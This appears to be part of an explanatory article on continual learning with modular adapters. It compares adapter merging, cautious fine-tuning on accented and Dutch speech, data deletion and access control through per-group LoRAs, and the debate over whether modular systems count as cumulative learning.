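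ChainLoRA divides each update into a part shared across tasks and a part specific to one task. Training on each task starts from the directions the previous task used, and a penalty encourages the specific part to stay separate. At the end, the method estimates the shared part from all the tasks and merges everything into a single adapter. Yin and colleagues report that it did better than every other method without replay on two benchmarks, including one with a long sequence of tasks. The merge requires storing every task's update until the end, so the method saves storage only afterwards.

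Merging can work well if the adapters are compatible. In *Neural Networks Remember More*, Zeng, Li and Ayesh (2025) trained a mid-sized language model on five datasets, covering news, questions, encyclopedia articles and two kinds of review. With small samples of the data, a single adapter trained in sequence averaged 29.0%, and replay reached 60.3%. Adding five adapters together reached 74.2%, close to the 75.6% of joint training. The tasks were fairly easy to reconcile, since two involved classifying reviews by sentiment and the other three involved classifying text by topic.

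The result depended on each adapter's starting parameters. On the full datasets, the merged model scored 77.2% when each adapter started from the trained parameters of the previous one, but 30.0% when each started afresh. For LoRA, the figures were 75.5% and 22.0%. Adapters that start independently probably come to use the same internal unit for different purposes, so adding their parameters mixes unrelated functions, while a shared starting point keeps the parameters comparable.

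*Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) also found that careful merging worked best. Across three language models and nine task orders, a single LoRA trained in sequence forgot the most, while O-LoRA and GainLoRA forgot less. SLAO, which merges each new task into one adapter, did best among the existing methods, though the paper's own merging method did better. KnOTS, which merges the adapters after training, forgot badly. Merging therefore needs to be tested for forgetting each time, whereas switching between separate adapters preserves the old tasks by construction.

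### Letting the shared weights move slowly

Keeping an adapter for each domain while letting the shared weights change a little is a compromise between freezing those weights and retraining them freely. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme compared these options on speech. One model learned six accents of English in turn: American, English, Australian, Indian, Scottish and Irish. The other learned Dutch in four parts, first from clean speech and then from spontaneous speech, alternating between the Netherlands and Belgium.

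Their hybrid, cautious fine-tuning, first trains the new domain's adapters with the shared weights frozen, then trains the whole network at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Earlier, when the model learns its first domain, they apply weight decay only to the shared weights, which encourages the adapters to learn whatever is specific to that domain.

The table gives the average word error rate over all domains at the end of training, where lower is better, followed by backward transfer in points. Each separate model started from the one before it, so it also benefited from earlier domains.

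| Method | English accents | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.25%, −2.5 | 42.32%, −12.1 |
| Replay | 14.20%, −1.3 | 39.29%, −7.3 |
| Adapters, shared weights frozen | 14.15%, 0 | 37.78%, 0 |
| Adapters, cautious fine-tuning | 13.45%, −0.5 | 34.64%, −2.4 |
| Separate models | 13.14%, 0 | 33.25%, 0 |

Freezing closed about half of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and separate models, while the hybrid, which uses cautious fine-tuning, closed about 85% of it in both languages. The hybrid did better because it learned new domains better. On spontaneous Belgian speech, the last domain in the Dutch sequence, its error rate was 39.9%, compared with 50.0% for the frozen network and 40.5% for the separate model. On the first domain, clean speech from the Netherlands, freezing preserved an error rate of 22.9%, while the hybrid's rose to 25.9% and ordinary fine-tuning's to 39.3%.

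Both features of the hybrid were necessary. After the first change of domain in Dutch, it had an average error rate of 23.20% and no forgetting. With the usual learning rate in the second stage, recognition of old speech got 2.7 points worse, and with both stages combined into one, recognition got 3.2 points worse. The one-step formula suggests that the order matters because the adapters have already removed much of the error on the new domain by the time the shared weights start to move, and a smaller error means smaller changes to the weights.

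The hybrid also worked without a domain label. Running each recording through every set of adapters and keeping the most confident transcript gave an error rate of 13.31% on the English accents, slightly better than using the correct label. Averaging all the adapters gave 13.75%. Each set had started from the previous one, as in Zeng and colleagues' successful merges, and accents of one language are more alike than the domains in most of the tests above. In Dutch, where the parts differed more, the two methods gave 35.72% and 36.38%, compared with 34.64% using the label.

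*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) makes a similar compromise for images, using separate channels for old and new tasks and gradually unfreezing the shared weights.

A hybrid no longer guarantees that performance on old domains is preserved, because its old adapters stay the same while the base under them changes with every new domain. Four or six domains are too few to show how far the errors would build up over a hundred. To measure that buildup, the company also has to keep test data for its old domains.

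### Checking, deleting and restricting

Exact separation has practical advantages that average accuracy does not measure. If a file comparison confirms that the shared weights and the road-sign adapter are unchanged, the company's old test results for signs still hold, as long as the app still selects that adapter for signs.

Separate modules also make it easier to remove data. A hospital may have to delete a patient's records, and a publisher may withdraw permission to use its articles. Removing every trace of a document from a single network trained on everything means retraining the whole network without it. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into groups and trains a LoRA on each. Deleting a document then requires retraining only the LoRA for its group, which is less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. Smaller groups make each deletion faster but require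 more adapters, while the total training time stays about the same.

The same division can enforce access rights. In Fleshman and colleagues' example, a cardiologist and a member of the finance office both ask a hospital's model what an average cardiac visit costs. The program first excludes the adapters that the user isn't allowed to use, then picks the most relevant of the rest, so only the cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records.

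The experiment used pages from 21 websites and treated each site as a separate access category. The model read the first half of a page and had to predict the second. With Llama 2 7B, perplexity was 2.4 when the model could use every adapter and 15.2 when it could not use the site's own adapter. The other three models showed the same pattern. Since the restricted adapter takes no part in the calculation, a prompt can't extract its contents, which is a much stronger protection than training a model to keep secrets.

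These guarantees cover only what the adapters learned. The base model may have been pretrained on the same pages, and deleting an adapter doesn't remove that knowledge. The router was also fitted to samples from every group, so the company has to refit it after a deletion, though this takes little compute.

Methods that transfer learning between domains weaken deletion guarantees further. If each adapter starts from the parameters of the previous one, as in Zeng and colleagues' method, a document in the second group can leave traces in the third adapter and all later ones. Cautious fine-tuning leaves traces in the shared weights. A company that wants to be able to delete a group's data completely must therefore start each adapter from parameters that were not trained on any other group's data, and give up transfer between domains.

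### Whether a modular system counts as a solution

The best reply to the charge that private parameters avoid the problem of forgetting is to question whether a single set of weights should have to learn everything. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* uses the example of a factory. If a detector still inspects its product reliably, the manufacturer can leave it unchanged and add another for the next product. The manufacturer needs correct inspections, whether they come from one file or twenty. On this view, the decision to train shared weights in sequence created the problem, and a design that makes that decision unnecessary solves it.

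*Physical AI* takes the opposite position for robots, stating that "independently adapted copies do not establish cumulative learning". A robot that has learned to open drawers in one kitchen should be better at opening them in the next, and what it learns there should improve its work in the first. By this standard, a system that adds a module for each kitchen keeps what it learned in each one but doesn't use it to improve in the others.

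The two positions partly concern different comparisons. Private parameters compare very well with sequential training because they prevent forgetting entirely. They fall short of joint training, which can both keep old skills and share new ones. The gap ranges from almost nothing for residual adapters on ten image collections to a clear deficit for separate detectors on MVTec. It may not matter in practice to someone who has lost the old data, since they can't train jointly.

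The disagreement also depends on how the data divides into domains. *One Adapter, One Pass* tested this with five visually distinct kinds of picture, each with ten classes. A separate adapter for each kind is a natural choice if each kind arrives as one complete task. The experimenters then spread the classes of each kind over several tasks, so training returned to the same adapter repeatedly, and each return made the statistics stored for its earlier classes obsolete. The performance of a single shared adapter changed by only 0.6 points. The paper concludes that isolation helps only when the tasks are clearly separated. This is usually true of product lines in a factory but not of the questions people ask a general assistant.

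A question about a hospital's liability for a wrong diagnosis requires both medical and legal knowledge. A system with one adapter for each field has stored the knowledge it needs but has never learned to use the two together. Combining adapters when the question arrives worked badly in Fleshman and colleagues' tests. Averaging the two most relevant adapters, instead of using only the most relevant one, raised perplexity from 2.4 to 19.5 with Llama 2 7B and from 3.1 to 588 with Gemma 7B. However, each test page came from one website and needed only one adapter, so the second could only interfere. Testing whether a system can combine separately stored knowledge would require questions that no single adapter can answer.
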